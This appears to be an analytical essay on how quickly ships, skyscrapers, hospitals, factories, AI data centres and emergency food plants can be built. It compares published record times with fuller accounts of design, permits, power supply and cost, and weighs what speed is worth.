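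Repetition speeds up construction only as long as the design stays the same. In 1944 several yards switched to the Victory ship, which was about the same size as the Liberty but faster and more refined. The yards kept much of their skill, and the first 16 ships of the simplest cargo version took 668,000 labor hours each, only about 11% more than the average Liberty. Build times suffered more. Those ships took an average of 105 days, about three times as long as late Liberties from the best yards. On another cargo version, build times fell from 129 days for each yard's first five ships to 78 after about thirty, still much longer than for Liberties. Each time self-reproducing industry had a better machine to build, it would likewise have to choose between copying the old one quickly and accepting some slow months while it learned to make the new one.

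## Record-fast buildings and factories

The Liberty yards became fast by building one design hundreds of times. Other builders have set records with a single building, and Forethought had feats like these in mind when it treated the cost of haste as a small factor. But the published times usually cover only the work on site, and a new factory adds nothing to output until somebody has designed it, obtained permits, ordered equipment and got it running.

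Total time can be much longer than site time. *Rapid Construction Techniques* (2023) describes a competition in which workers built an ordinary timber-framed house in under three hours, without prefabricating any of it. A team from all the trades had spent months designing the house and planning the work. On the day, many workers stood waiting for the few minutes when they were needed.

### How long the Empire State Building took

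The Empire State Building opened on 1 May 1931. It took between 11 months and nearly two years, depending on when we start counting.

| Counting from | Time to opening |
|---|---|
| The first idea, after 1 June 1929 | up to 23 months |
| The public announcement, 29 August 1929 | 20 months |
| The start of demolition, autumn 1929 | about 18 months |
| The first steel column, 17 March 1930 | 13½ months |

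The early dates come from *Building Fast and Slow* and *Building Fast and Slow Part II*, which compare the project with the World Trade Center. The last row is the construction time of "one year and 45 days" given in *How the Empire State Building Was Built in Record Time* (Ott, 2024). Architectural Record counts 11 months from the first steel, so its count must end well before the opening.

The opening date mattered because New York leases expired on 1 May and 1 October, and a building that missed one date would sit empty until the next. The schedule shaped almost every part of the design. The architects used standard systems and repeated parts wherever they could. The outside has 5,704 aluminium panels in only 18 variations. Masons usually had to cut stone on site to fit brackets on the steel frame, but here an extra beam outside the frame carried the stone. This sped up the masons' work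 and let the mill start on the steel before the stonework design was final. Robert Shreve, one of the architects, said they tried to make each trade independent, so that one late crew wouldn't hold up the rest. When a quarry couldn't deliver the chosen marble in time, they switched to another marble.

The team also overlapped demolition, design and construction. Foundation work began before the old hotel on the site was fully demolished, and engineers designed each level of steel only a month before the order was due at the mill. This approach departed from the slow planning that Flyvbjerg and Gardner recommend, but it worked, partly because the parts were familiar and partly because the owners, architects, engineers and contractor settled the details together before issuing drawings.

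The steel travelled from Pittsburgh by train, barge and truck. Kalayjian (1996) reports in *Owner, Architect, Builder, Banker* that the average piece was riveted in place four days after it left the furnace. At the peak, nearly 500 trucks arrived each day, and a driver who missed his slot had to come back the next day. Hoists lifted materials through holes left in the floors, and carts on small railway tracks took them across each storey. The frame rose about four storeys a week and reached the 85th floor in September 1930. Workers finished the concrete floors two weeks later. The stone, windows, lifts and interiors followed the steel up the building.

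Kalayjian compares these stages with those of Worldwide Plaza, a Manhattan development of the late 1980s with about the same total floor area.

| | Empire State Building | Worldwide Plaza |
|---|---|---|
| Official review | negligible | 17 months |
| Design | 9 months | 18 months |
| Excavation and foundations | 6 months | 8 months |
| Steel frame | 7 months | 12 months |
| Lifts | 9 months | 10 months |
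| Heating, plumbing and wiring | 10 months | 12 months |
| Exterior masonry | 7 months | 15 months |
| Interior finishing | 11 months | 12 months |
| Whole project, with overlaps | 21 months | 53 months |

The site tasks in the table would have taken 50 months at the Empire State Building if done one after another. The builders finished them in 18 by having the trades work on different floors at once. Worldwide Plaza took 32 months longer overall. Its site work took 31 months, 13 more than the Empire State Building's, so the other 19 extra months came before construction began. A builder who matched the 1930 crews' speed on site but kept the 1980s approvals and design process would still have needed more than three years.

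Accounts differ on whether the crews worked unusual hours. Kalayjian says they worked day and night shifts whenever possible, while *Building Fast and Slow* says they rarely worked at night and kept to a five-day week. Salem Press' *The Empire State Building* puts the total at 7 million labour hours. Over 410 days, that works out to about 3,000 people working 40-hour weeks, and nearly 3,500 worked on the site at its busiest. So the job probably didn't need much overtime.

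The work was still hard on people. Kalayjian reports 14 deaths, compared with one at the Chrysler Building, and suspects that the tight schedule put workers at greater risk. The Chrysler Building has less than half the floor area, which could explain some of the gap but not all of it. A tally posted under *Building Fast and Slow* gives only five deaths, and if that is correct, there is much less to explain. Paul Starrett, whose firm ran the site, wrote that the strain gave him "a rather severe nervous breakdown".

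### Was the Empire State Building cheap because it was fast?

The building cost much less than estimated. The usually cited figures are $41 million actual and $50 million estimated, both including land. Barr and Ahlfeldt (2020) break them down in *Data, Notes, and References for Blog Post*.

| | Developers' estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $34 million | $24.7 million |
| Land | $16 million | $16 million |
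| Total | $50 million | $41 million |

The whole saving was on the building, which cost 27% less than expected. Some of the saving came from the Depression. Prices in general fell about 11% between 1929 and 1931. Applied to the whole estimate, that fall would account for $3.7 million, or 40%, of the saving. In practice it would account for less, because the builders bought a good deal in 1930, before prices had fallen that far. But the price of building work may have fallen faster than prices in general. Kalayjian says that the developers bought most of their materials at steep discounts, because few other large projects were under way, and probably paid lower wages than they had planned.

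The estimate is also uncertain. Kalayjian gives $44 million for the building and $60 million in all, which would make the saving on the building $19 million. Starrett claimed only that his firm finished $2 million under budget. If he meant the same $24.7 million, the working budget was about $27 million, and most of the fall from $34 million came from a lower budget rather than savings during the work. The $41 million also doesn't include interest or fees, which the estimate may have included.

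So we can learn little about the price of speed from the saving. Some measures that saved time also saved money. The thin stone panels used perhaps a quarter as much stone per cubic foot of building as a typical stone-clad building, and metal trim hid the panels' edges, so nobody had to finish the edges. But other measures, such as the extra beam, must have added cost. Nobody priced the same tower on a slower schedule, so the crash premium could have been positive or negative.

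We can still estimate what the speed was worth to the owners. By their own figures, the finished building would earn about $3.6 million a year after running costs. Opening in October instead of May would have lost them about $1.5 million, or 4% of the construction estimate, so a premium of about that much would have been worth paying. But they had let only 28% of the space by opening day, so finishing on time earned them much less than they had hoped.

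### The Wuhan hospitals

In January 2020, as COVID-19 filled Wuhan's hospitals, the city began building two more. Work on the first, Huoshenshan, which had 1,000 beds and about 34,000 square metres of floor space, began on the night of 23 January. The builders handed it over on 2 February, and it took its first patients two days later. Leishenshan, with about 1,600 beds and more than twice the floor space, was started a couple of days after Huoshenshan and admitted patients from 8 February.

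In Wuhan, total time was hardly longer than site time, because most of the preparation had already been done. Beijing had built a similar hospital in a week during the SARS outbreak of 2003, and the designers started from its drawings. They planned the wards around prefabricated rooms that Chinese factories already made in large numbers for site offices and dormitories. A standard room measures about 6 by 3 metres, so Huoshenshan would have needed up to 1,900. The state waived or sped up the usual approvals, and the builders could call on suppliers across the country while most other sites were shut for the New Year holiday.

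About 7,000 people worked on Huoshenshan in shifts around the clock. If they averaged ten hours a day for ten days, they put in 700,000 hours, or about 21 per square metre. An American house takes about 9 hours per square metre, based on figures in *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter 2025). A hospital for infectious patients needs far more ducts and pipes than a house, so haste can't explain the whole difference. But the 21 hours exclude the work of prefabricating the rooms. The site must also have been crowded. Two equal shifts would put 3,500 people at work at once, while the floor space had room for about 1,800 by Hanna's rule of 200 square feet each, though some would have been working outdoors.

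The speed almost certainly cost extra, but it is hard to say how much. The central government gave 300 million yuan (about $43 million) towards the two hospitals, or only about 2,600 yuan per square metre, but this was a grant, not the final bill. Together the hospitals treated about 5,000 patients, and they closed in mid-April after about ten weeks. Sturdier hospitals, built more slowly, would have cost less per year of use but opened too late for the epidemic. A factory has to run for longer than ten weeks to repay its cost, so its owner can't save time by building it to last only that long.

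### Tesla's 168 days

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is closer to what an expanding industry would have to build, so forecasters use it as a benchmark. Tesla says it took 168 working days to go from getting the construction permits to finishing the building, which is nearly eight months on a five-day week.

Tesla had signed its agreement with the city in July 2018 and bought the land that October. It broke ground in January 2019, began trial production in October and delivered its first Shanghai-built cars, to employees, on 30 December. That is nearly 18 months from the agreement to the first deliveries, and almost 12 from breaking ground. The 168 days don't account for the time needed to get the machines either. A car plant needs presses, welding robots and a paint shop, all with long delivery times. Tesla started trial production within weeks of finishing the building, so it must have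 ordered this equipment long before.

Most of the design work also came earlier. The factory made the Model 3, which Tesla had already spent a difficult year learning to mass-produce in California. Even the finished plant depended on factories abroad. Tesla said that only about 30% of the parts came from China at first. By the end of 2019 the plant could make about 3,000 cars a week, or 150,000 a year. Tesla had planned for 500,000 a year, and output came close to that only in 2021, after the company had extended the plant to make a second model.

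The construction lag was probably about a year, from breaking ground to the first cars, since signing an agreement ties up few resources. Using the 168 days instead would make expansion look considerably easier than it was, because an economy growing at a rate of 0.8 a year expands by about 70% in eight months and more than doubles in twelve. But an economy that built the same plant repeatedly could reuse the design and order machines in advance, as Tesla partly did.

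Tesla said its Shanghai factory cost about 65% less per unit of capacity than its Model 3 production line in the United States, so a very fast build can also be cheap. But Shanghai was Tesla's second attempt at the same product, with a simpler layout and Chinese prices. Nobody knows what the factory would have cost on a two-year schedule, so, as with the Empire State Building, we can't tell how much building fast changed the cost.

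### Moving the work into a factory

Broad Group, a Chinese maker of air conditioners, has gone furthest in moving construction work off site. In 2015 it put up a 57-storey tower in Changsha in 19 working days, or three storeys a day, after spending about four and a half months making the modules. The total was at least five months, which is still very fast for a tower of that height. Much of the saving comes from using the land and cranes for less time, because most of the work happens in the factory before they are needed.

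The method has hardly spread. Ricón (2018), in *Building skyscrapers, and spending on major projects*, suggests that owners want distinctive towers, which are hard to build from standard parts, and that builders and regulators are wary of the method. He calls this speculation. He also notes that Broad's towers stand conveniently close to its factory.

Potter, who writes mainly about houses, thinks the economics are poor anyway. Modules are bulky, so a factory can usually serve only customers within about a day's drive. The modules need extra structure to survive the journey and extra connectors to join them on arrival. Sites, climates and local rules vary, which keeps production runs short. Building thousands of identical factories would allow longer runs, but the builders would still have to move the modules, and would first have to build the plants that make them.

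### A century of skyscrapers

Builders today aren't much faster than those who put up the Empire State Building with the tools of 1930. Ricón collected data on buildings over 200 metres tall and calculated how many metres they rose per year of construction. The early skyscrapers rose quickly, and later ones settled at a slower pace. Leaving out Broad Group and a doubtful North Korean record, he found that even the speed of each year's fastest building had hardly improved in almost a century, with a peak around the Great Depression. The results were much the same for concrete and steel frames. *Empire State Building Project* (2010), an engineering study, reported that nobody had since beaten the Empire State Building's rate of construction.

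The data are rough because they record only whole years and sometimes include periods when work had stopped. The Empire State Building, which is 381 metres tall without its later antenna, rose 381 metres a year if we count 1930 to 1931 as one year, 339 if we count the 410 days from the first column, and 254 if we count the full 18 months on site. Height also ignores how wide a building is. Donnelly's *Skyscraper construction speed by city* reports that Potter used floor area instead, for 986 skyscrapers completed in 39 cities between 2000 and 2020. Canadian builders averaged half the speed of American ones. Both countries can buy much the same cranes and concrete, so much of the difference must come from how they organise and regulate the work, or from what they choose to build.

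Ricón also checked whether the Empire State Building was expensive. He gets about $3,300 per square metre of usable space in 2018 prices, compared with about $2,000 for the Sears Tower in Chicago and $3,100 for the John Hancock Center. But he uses the $41 million cost, which includes the land. Without the land, the cost was $24.7 million, or about $2,050 per square metre, close to the Sears Tower's. Depression discounts lowered the Empire State Building's cost, and the figures for the other buildings may cover different things, but the comparison shows no sign of a large premium for speed.

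Idle suppliers may partly explain the peak around the Depression. When little else is being built, a builder gets steel sooner and cheaper, and Kalayjian says this happened at the Empire State Building. The Wuhan builders also had idle suppliers, but an economy trying to build as many factories as possible would have none. Idle suppliers can't be the whole explanation, because Starrett's firm built the 70-storey Bank of Manhattan tower in under a year and was already working on it in the summer of 1929, before the crash.

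### Why records mislead

A record time is the fastest of many attempts, so it would look impressive even if all builders had equally good methods. Suppose the build times of 1,000 similar towers vary by about 30% either way because of weather, luck and team quality (more exactly, their logarithms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3). The fastest would take about 38% of the typical time. A builder who copied everything about that project except its luck should expect the typical time.

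One test of a fast build is whether the same builder can repeat it. Starrett's firm did, with two very fast towers in a row. China did too with its emergency hospitals, since both of the Wuhan ones and the earlier one in Beijing opened within about two weeks of the start of work. Tesla's record looks weaker. It began clearing land for a similar factory near Berlin in early 2020 and planned to open it in July 2021, but delivered the first cars in March 2022. Despite Tesla's added experience, the project took about twice as long as in Shanghai, so a forecast based only on Shanghai would have been wrong by a year. German permits and lawsuits caused some of the delay, and the pandemic contributed.

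Speed records also tend to leave out what happened afterwards. Ricón looked into several famous projects, including the P-80, an American jet fighter from the Second World War. Its makers built the first prototype in 143 days, working ten hours a day, seven days a week. The aircraft then seems to have been unsafe in testing, and it took much longer to get into production. Ricón concluded that each case needs its own explanation, and that wars and races explain many of them.

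Failed attempts are harder to find, because nobody keeps a list of them. Broad Group planned to follow its early towers with Sky City, a skyscraper more than 800 metres tall that it said it could build in 90 days. Broad broke ground in 2013, but the authorities soon stopped the work, and Broad never built the tower. People remember Sky City because Broad advertised it widely. A smaller firm that abandoned a rushed factory, or spent two years repairing one, would have had good reason not to publicize it.

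## AI data centres built in months

AI companies are willing to pay a great deal to open their data centres sooner. The five largest American cloud providers have pledged $650–700 billion for AI data centres in 2026, according to the trade publication Construction Owners. If enough money could always speed up construction, we should see it at these sites. The best-known record for fast construction belongs to Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee. As with Tesla's factory in Shanghai, that record depends on what was already on the site when the count began.

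### What took 122 days

In September 2024 Musk announced that xAI had brought 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) online in 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). He had initially been quoted 18 to 24 months for a new data centre, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*.

xAI saved much of that time by not putting up a building. It took over a factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020, which came with a roof, a lot of floor space and 15 megawatts (MW) of power. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, write that xAI built the site "from scratch", but SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that xAI reused the factory's shell. (SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026.) The 122 days went mainly on power equipment, liquid cooling, networking and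 the chips themselves.

The figure is about right for that work. The research group Epoch AI tracks large data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first visible work, a new road, to 24 April 2024, which is 131 days before Musk's announcement. The first 25,000 chips were running by 11 August.

The site was far from finished in September, though. The chips and their servers needed about 139 MW, nine times what the factory had. xAI made up much of the difference with gas turbines, but didn't get a permit for them until July 2025, ten months after the announcement. Epoch AI's images show a second substation almost connected in March 2025 and a third with its cables attached by February 2026.

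xAI also replaced its first cooling system. It had started with air-cooled chillers, which are quick to install, and in autumn 2025 it began removing them and adding large cooling towers. Epoch AI estimates that the site's computing capacity fell by about a quarter for roughly seven weeks during the change. If so, xAI paid part of the price of its speed a year after the record. It may still have come out ahead, because the chips had been running for that year, and chillers can be used again elsewhere.

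### Colossus 2

xAI's second data centre in Memphis seems to have gone up even faster. SpaceX gives 91 days for its first cluster of 110,000 GPUs and 64 days for a second cluster of the same size. It compares these with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data centre on an empty site. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has dated images of the same work, and they give longer times.

| | SpaceX | Epoch AI |
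|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 GPUs (130 MW) | 122 days | 131 days |
| Colossus 2, first cluster (210 MW) | 91 days | 192–233 days |
| Colossus 2, second cluster (220 MW) | 64 days | 86–169 days after the first |

Crews began clearing land next to an existing building on 28 February 2025. The turbines that would power the site were not fully connected on 8 September but looked ready on 19 October, which gives the range of 192 to 233 days. Counting back SpaceX's 91 days from 19 October gives 20 July, when crews had already been at work for nearly five months. SpaceX probably started its count when the building was ready for the chips. Its figure is a fair measure of how fast xAI can install computers, but not of the construction lag. By Epoch AI's dates, the first cluster at Colossus 2 took longer than the one at Colossus 1, though it was also more than 50% larger.

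Building fast apparently didn't raise construction costs. In a confidential draft of its filing, SpaceX put the construction cost of the first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, against an industry benchmark of $12.3 million. That comes to about $1.2 billion for the two clusters, compared with $5.3 billion at the benchmark rate. In the public version, SpaceX omitted both figures and said only that costs were "considerably lower" than benchmarks. The draft's summary doesn't list what the $2.7 million covers. If it leaves out the existing building, or the turbines and batteries, SpaceX is comparing part of a data centre with a whole one. The gap therefore doesn't show that building fast saved money.

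Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculates from the $2.7 million that SpaceX could recover its spending in under a month. The AI company Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use about 325,000 GPUs at the two sites. But this calculation leaves out the GPUs, which cost far more than the building. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of the full capital cost, the equipment that Anthropic rents cost about $22 billion, which its payments would take around 17 months to cover, before running costs.

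### How long other sites take

Epoch AI starts timing each site at the first visible land clearing or construction. It treats a site as operational at the first sign that the site is drawing power, or when images show a finished building with cooling and power equipment. If it has no better evidence, it assumes that fitting out a building takes 150 days after the roof is complete. That assumption makes the times to first operation less useful for our purpose, because the data might not show it if a crew fitted out a building in 60 days. The last milestone is one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of power for the whole facility, including cooling.

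Sites took, or were expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which seems to have missed its target date of February 2026 by a few months. Epoch AI estimates that the computers there could draw 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June. With Epoch AI's usual allowance of 40% for cooling and other losses, the whole facility passed one gigawatt between those dates, 13 to 15½ months after land clearing. That is still very fast for a plant that uses as much electricity as a million American homes.

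Builders with slower methods have kept up with xAI in size, partly because some started earlier. In Epoch AI's records, the largest AI data centre by computing power between February and May 2026 was first Meta's Prometheus, then the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic, then Prometheus again. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists New Carlisle as having the most power for its computers by November, at about 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. These estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong.

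In spring 2025, Meta began putting GPUs in what the industry calls tents while its permanent buildings were still under construction. These are climate-controlled fabric structures with prefabricated power and cooling modules. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) dates land clearing at one such site to 27 April 2025 and the first structures to 22 June, eight weeks later. SynMax, which sells satellite tracking of building sites, calls this the fastest project of 2025. But Meta's 11 projects took longer on average than the rest of the industry's. SynMax leaves the tents out of its median because they carry a higher risk of operating problems.

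Even without the tents, building has sped up. SynMax tracked 138 American projects due to open in 2025, and the median build was five months shorter than in its older data. Large sites were often built as quickly as small ones, or more quickly. SynMax credits standard modular designs and owners who control more of their own supply chain. If that is right, much of the gain came from better methods, as it did with the Liberty ships, and not from paying crews to hurry.

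According to Construction Owners, Amazon's "Titus" initiative aims to build redesigned data centres in eight months, while a large facility usually takes 18 to 36 months from planning to commissioning. The eight-month target may not include planning, so the two figures may not be comparable.

Satellite images show when chillers and turbines arrive, but not injuries, leaks or faulty wiring. We can't tell from these images, or from the speed figures that owners publish, whether the fastest sites were also more dangerous to build or less reliable to run.

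### What a month is worth

In a talk in April 2026, Catherine Hunt Ryan, who heads the manufacturing and technology business of the construction company Bechtel, gave figures for the financial value of building fast. Bermudez (2026), in *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center*, reports that a one-gigawatt site costs about $15 billion to build, plus $35 billion for chips, and earns an estimated $29 million a day once open. Hunt Ryan added that moving the schedule by six months changes total revenue by more than $2 billion.

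The last figure, "more than $2 billion", looks much too low, because six months of revenue at $29 million a day comes to $5.3 billion. The statement is still true, and $2 billion may be closer to what is left after running costs, but using it as the revenue at stake would understate the value of speed by more than half.

Current computing prices suggest that even $5.3 billion is low. In *SpaceX*, the commentator robonomics estimates that Anthropic's contract pays about $25 billion a year per gigawatt, more than twice Bechtel's rate. The same analysis describes a deal with Google at $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, about twice as much per chip as Anthropic's contract.

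Revenue is also an imperfect measure of the value of opening early, because a site that opens a month early and closes a month early earns the same amount, only sooner. But owners lose a month of delay for good if their equipment goes out of date whether or not it is used, as AI chips largely do. Hunt Ryan expects owners to replace them every four to six years. If $35 billion of chips last five years, each month they sit unused without a building wastes about $0.6 billion of their value.

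| How to value one month at a one-gigawatt site | Value | Share of the $15 billion building cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bechtel's "more than $2 billion" for six months | over $0.3 billion | 2% |
| One month of the chips' life | $0.6 billion | 4% |
| Bechtel's $29 million a day | $0.9 billion | 6% |
| Anthropic's contract | $2.1 billion | 14% |

In Zarenski's example of overtime, 60-hour weeks shortened a 30-month project by six months and added 14% to its cost, which would be $2.1 billion for a $15 billion building. Six months of the chips' life is worth $3.5 billion, so the owner should pay for the overtime. The decision is close only if six months are worth Bechtel's lower figure of "more than $2 billion". This comparison assumes that labour determines how long the project takes, which is often untrue of a data centre.

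Data centre owners' incentive to build fast is already stronger than in today's wider economy, though weaker than it would be in a very fast-growing one. A site's yearly revenue is about 21% of its full capital cost at Bechtel's rate and about 50% at Anthropic's. These are not profit rates, because the owner still has to pay for electricity, staff and new chips. But both are far above a 5% interest rate, and owners build quickly as a result.

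However, part of the reward for speed comes from scarcity. Anthropic pays so much because it can't get enough computing elsewhere, and if every owner opened six months earlier, the price would probably fall. Opening a month earlier is therefore worth more to one company than to the whole industry.

A data centre also ties up less capital during construction than a factory that takes equally long to build. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a gigawatt of server power at $44 billion, of which $30 billion is computing hardware that can arrive near the end. If the owner spends the other $14 billion evenly and cuts the build from two years to eight months, the average dollar spent on the building is tied up for eight months less. In an economy growing at a rate of 0.8 a year, this would justify paying up to 70% more for the building, which would add only 22% to the cost of the whole site. The site's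 schedule doesn't include the time needed to make the chips.

### Gas turbines instead of the grid

Electricity is the hardest thing to get quickly, so many owners now generate their own. Bechtel puts the cost of a gigawatt of dedicated power at a little over $2 billion. A data centre with revenue of $29 million a day earns that back if the turbines let it open ten weeks sooner. Even if cooling and spare turbines raise the cost to $3 billion, opening 15 weeks sooner is enough. Fuel has little effect on the payback time. If turbine power cost $50 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, a gigawatt would cost an extra $1.2 million a day, or about 4% of revenue.

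SpaceX has ordered $2.8 billion of turbines. WIRED reports an $805 million deal in March 2026, with purchases running through 2029, and a $2 billion deal in April for mobile turbines and related equipment.

Building fast also affects the people who live near the turbines. xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, according to Epoch AI. Mississippi's regulators have said that portable turbines can run for a year without an air permit. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI for allegedly running 27 turbines without a permit. xAI added 19 more between late March and early May, for a total of 46, according to Gizmodo. According to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, the facility's yearly emissions allegedly include more than 5,000 tons of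 nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency had found xAI was running turbines in violation of federal law. But the administration later asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's suit, which a judge refused to do in October (*Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). On 30 October the court also rejected xAI's own attempt to end the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air quality plan. The court hasn't decided whether xAI broke the law.

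SpaceX acknowledges in its filing that an injunction or a revoked permit could hurt its AI business. At Bechtel's rate, every month that a court kept a gigawatt idle would cost about $0.9 billion, so a long shutdown could cancel what xAI gained by not waiting. So far, xAI has been able to use the power while the case continues. An owner that can earn billions by starting early has a strong reason to build before resolving disputes about permits.

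### Where money stops buying time

Data centre owners who pay for turbines are usually trying to avoid the queue for a grid connection. In Northern Virginia, which has many data centres, the time to connect a new one grew from two years to as much as seven between 2022 and 2024, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests altogether, so for a while owners there could not have bought a place in the queue at any price.

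A wait like this can be long even when the work itself is quick. Suppose a factory finishes 100 large transformers a year, each takes six months to make, and the factory has 250 unstarted orders. A new customer waits two and a half years for a slot and another six months for the transformer. A rich customer could pay someone near the front to swap places, and get a transformer in six months. But the factory still makes only 100 a year, so the customer who gave up the place now waits three years. If every customer offers more, the price goes up and the average wait stays the same until the factory expands or some customers give up.

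Making a transformer that way takes at least six months, and the other two and a half years of the wait come from a shortage of factories. More factories would remove the queue, but someone has to build them first, and an economy that is expanding everything at once may have queues for many inputs. A forecast that treats the full three years as the time it takes to make a transformer would make industrial growth look much slower than it has to be.

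The same reasoning applies to Northern Virginia. The work needed to connect one data centre probably didn't grow by five years between 2022 and 2024, so most of the added time must be spent waiting behind other projects or waiting for new power lines and power plants that many projects need. Building those lines and plants is real construction, but it serves a whole region and doesn't have to start again for each site.

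Owners who turn to gas turbines to avoid the queue for the grid join a queue for turbines instead, and turbine makers can't expand quickly either. SpaceX's March order runs through 2029, perhaps because the company wants to spread out its purchases, but perhaps because it couldn't get everything sooner. Owners who order first get most of the benefit, so xAI's experience is a poor guide to what would happen if everyone copied it.

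Skilled workers are scarce too. Bechtel expects a one-gigawatt site to need more than 5,000 craft workers at its peak. Construction Owners puts the industry's shortage at roughly 350,000 workers a month, and specialists such as electricians and pipefitters are the hardest to find. Contractors who can't hire enough specialists spread the same people over more tasks, which leads to mistakes. Construction Owners is arguing for software to ease the problem, so it has a reason to stress the shortage. A single owner can hire electricians away from other sites, but the industry as a whole has to train more.

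As a result, many projects are finished late or never built. Nearly 600 American projects, totalling more than 30 gigawatts, were once scheduled to open in 2026. By April, SynMax expected only about 200 of them, totalling around 10 gigawatts, to open that year. At Bechtel's rate, 30 gigawatts would require 150,000 craft workers if all the sites needed their peak workforce at the same time, compared with 50,000 for 10 gigawatts. SynMax's finding that construction times have fallen by five months covers only projects that broke ground, so it leaves out those that stall or are cancelled before construction starts.

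More than 70 gigawatt-scale data centres have been proposed in the United States. One of the projects in trouble is Project Matador in Amarillo, Texas, where Fermi America promised a very large campus. Workers began clearing land in October 2025, the month the company went public, and Fermi paused construction in February 2026. It had originally said it would finish the first million square feet in April 2026, but satellite images from that month showed the site essentially unchanged since February, according to Cleanview.

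OpenAI has had difficulties despite its far greater resources. The developers of Stargate, its $500 billion programme of data centres, thought waiting for the grid would be too slow, but Cleanview finds that Stargate's sites are taking longer and costing more than competitors'. OpenAI has pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and Epoch AI lists financing, equipment and local opposition as the main obstacles to the rest of the programme. Lordstown, Ohio, where one of the sites is under way, has banned any further data centres.

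## Emergency food factories built around the clock

Each data centre owner decides alone how much to pay for speed, even if paying more lengthens everyone else's wait for turbines and electricians. García Martínez, Pearce and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Methane Single Cell Protein* what would happen if the world instead put a single budget into one kind of factory. Several of them work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

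The scenario is a nuclear war, volcanic eruption or asteroid impact that blocks enough sunlight to make harvests fail for five to ten years. The world's food reserves would last three to six months. Some bacteria grow on methane, the main component of natural gas, and a factory can dry them into a protein-rich powder. Nobody has built such factories in an emergency, so all the figures below are estimates.

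### Two ways to spend the same budget

The standard plant makes 100,800 tonnes of powder a year. Its estimated cost comes mostly from a company's projection, because there was no real data yet from a full-size plant. García Martínez and colleagues compare building it at the normal pace with building it 24 hours a day, seven days a week. In both cases they cap the world's spending at $489 billion a year, the amount that the chemical, power, paper and similar industries normally invest. They use this cap as a proxy for the workers, materials and equipment that these industries could redirect.

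| | Normal pace | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before work starts | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Construction | 87 weeks | 27 weeks |
| Start-up at half output | 22 weeks | 22 weeks |
| Time to full output | 113 weeks | 53 weeks |
| Cost of one plant | $329 million | $481 million |
| Plants the budget buys each year | 1,490 | 1,020 |

Building around the clock shortens construction time by 69%, but it shortens the wait for full output by only 53%, because commissioning takes as long as before. At this pace, the plants could supply 7–11% of the world's protein needs at the end of the first year, and 100% after 2.5 to 4.5 years.

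### Where the 32% and 47% come from

The estimate that round-the-clock work takes 32% of the normal time and raises labour costs by 47% comes from an earlier ALLFED study. *Rapid repurposing of pulp and paper mills, biorefineries, and breweries* (Throup, García Martínez and colleagues, 2021) examines how fast the world could make sugar from wood and straw.

Throup and colleagues started from a 40-hour week. A full week has 168 hours, so if crews worked equally well at all hours, construction would take 24% of the normal time. But about three-quarters of those hours fall outside the normal shift. The researchers put that share, s, into a formula from Hanna and colleagues' study of shift work, in which the loss of output per hour is 0.2205 + 0.0715 × ln(s), or 20% here. Dividing 24% by 0.8 gives 30% of the normal time, slightly less than the 32% they report. On an 87-week project, this difference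 is less than two weeks. (Their printed formula multiplies where it should divide, which would give 19%.)

The labour cost estimate is based on four crews, three of which get 20% extra pay for unsocial hours. The weekly wage bill is therefore 1 + 3 × 1.2 = 4.6 times the normal one. Construction takes 32% of the normal time, so the total labour cost is 4.6 × 0.32 = 1.47 times what it would normally be.

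The same figures imply about a third more labour hours, because working 168 hours a week instead of 40 for 32% of the normal time takes 1.34 times the hours. That is a productivity loss of 26%, worse than the 20% from the formula. Four 40-hour crews cover only 160 of the week's 168 hours. With this corrected, labour cost rises by 44% if construction takes 30% of the normal time and by 55% if it takes 32%, so 47% is a fair summary of what the assumptions imply.

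Those assumptions go beyond Hanna's data. Losses in Hanna and colleagues' model stop at 17%, reached when about half the hours are shift work. In his sister study of sheet metal contractors, Hanna had data only for shares between 2% and 53%, and warned readers not to apply his equation outside that range. Even so, doubling the share of shift work adds only five percentage points to the loss. A larger concern is that the formula describes weekday shifts on ordinary projects, and four crews working nights and weekends for six months could lose more output per hour. If they lost 40%, construction would take 35 weeks, and labour would cost nearly twice as much as normal.

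Other ALLFED papers reuse the same estimate, so they don't provide independent support for it. One example is *Potential of microbial protein from hydrogen for preventing mass starvation* (García Martínez, Egbejimba and colleagues, 2021).

Throup and colleagues also considered simply adding workers, but by Hanna's crowding formula, doubling a plant's workforce from 1,720 to 3,440 would cut each worker's hourly output by 43% and shorten construction by only 13%. They rejected overtime too, because within six weeks a crew working 50-hour weeks loses more output per hour than the round-the-clock crews would.

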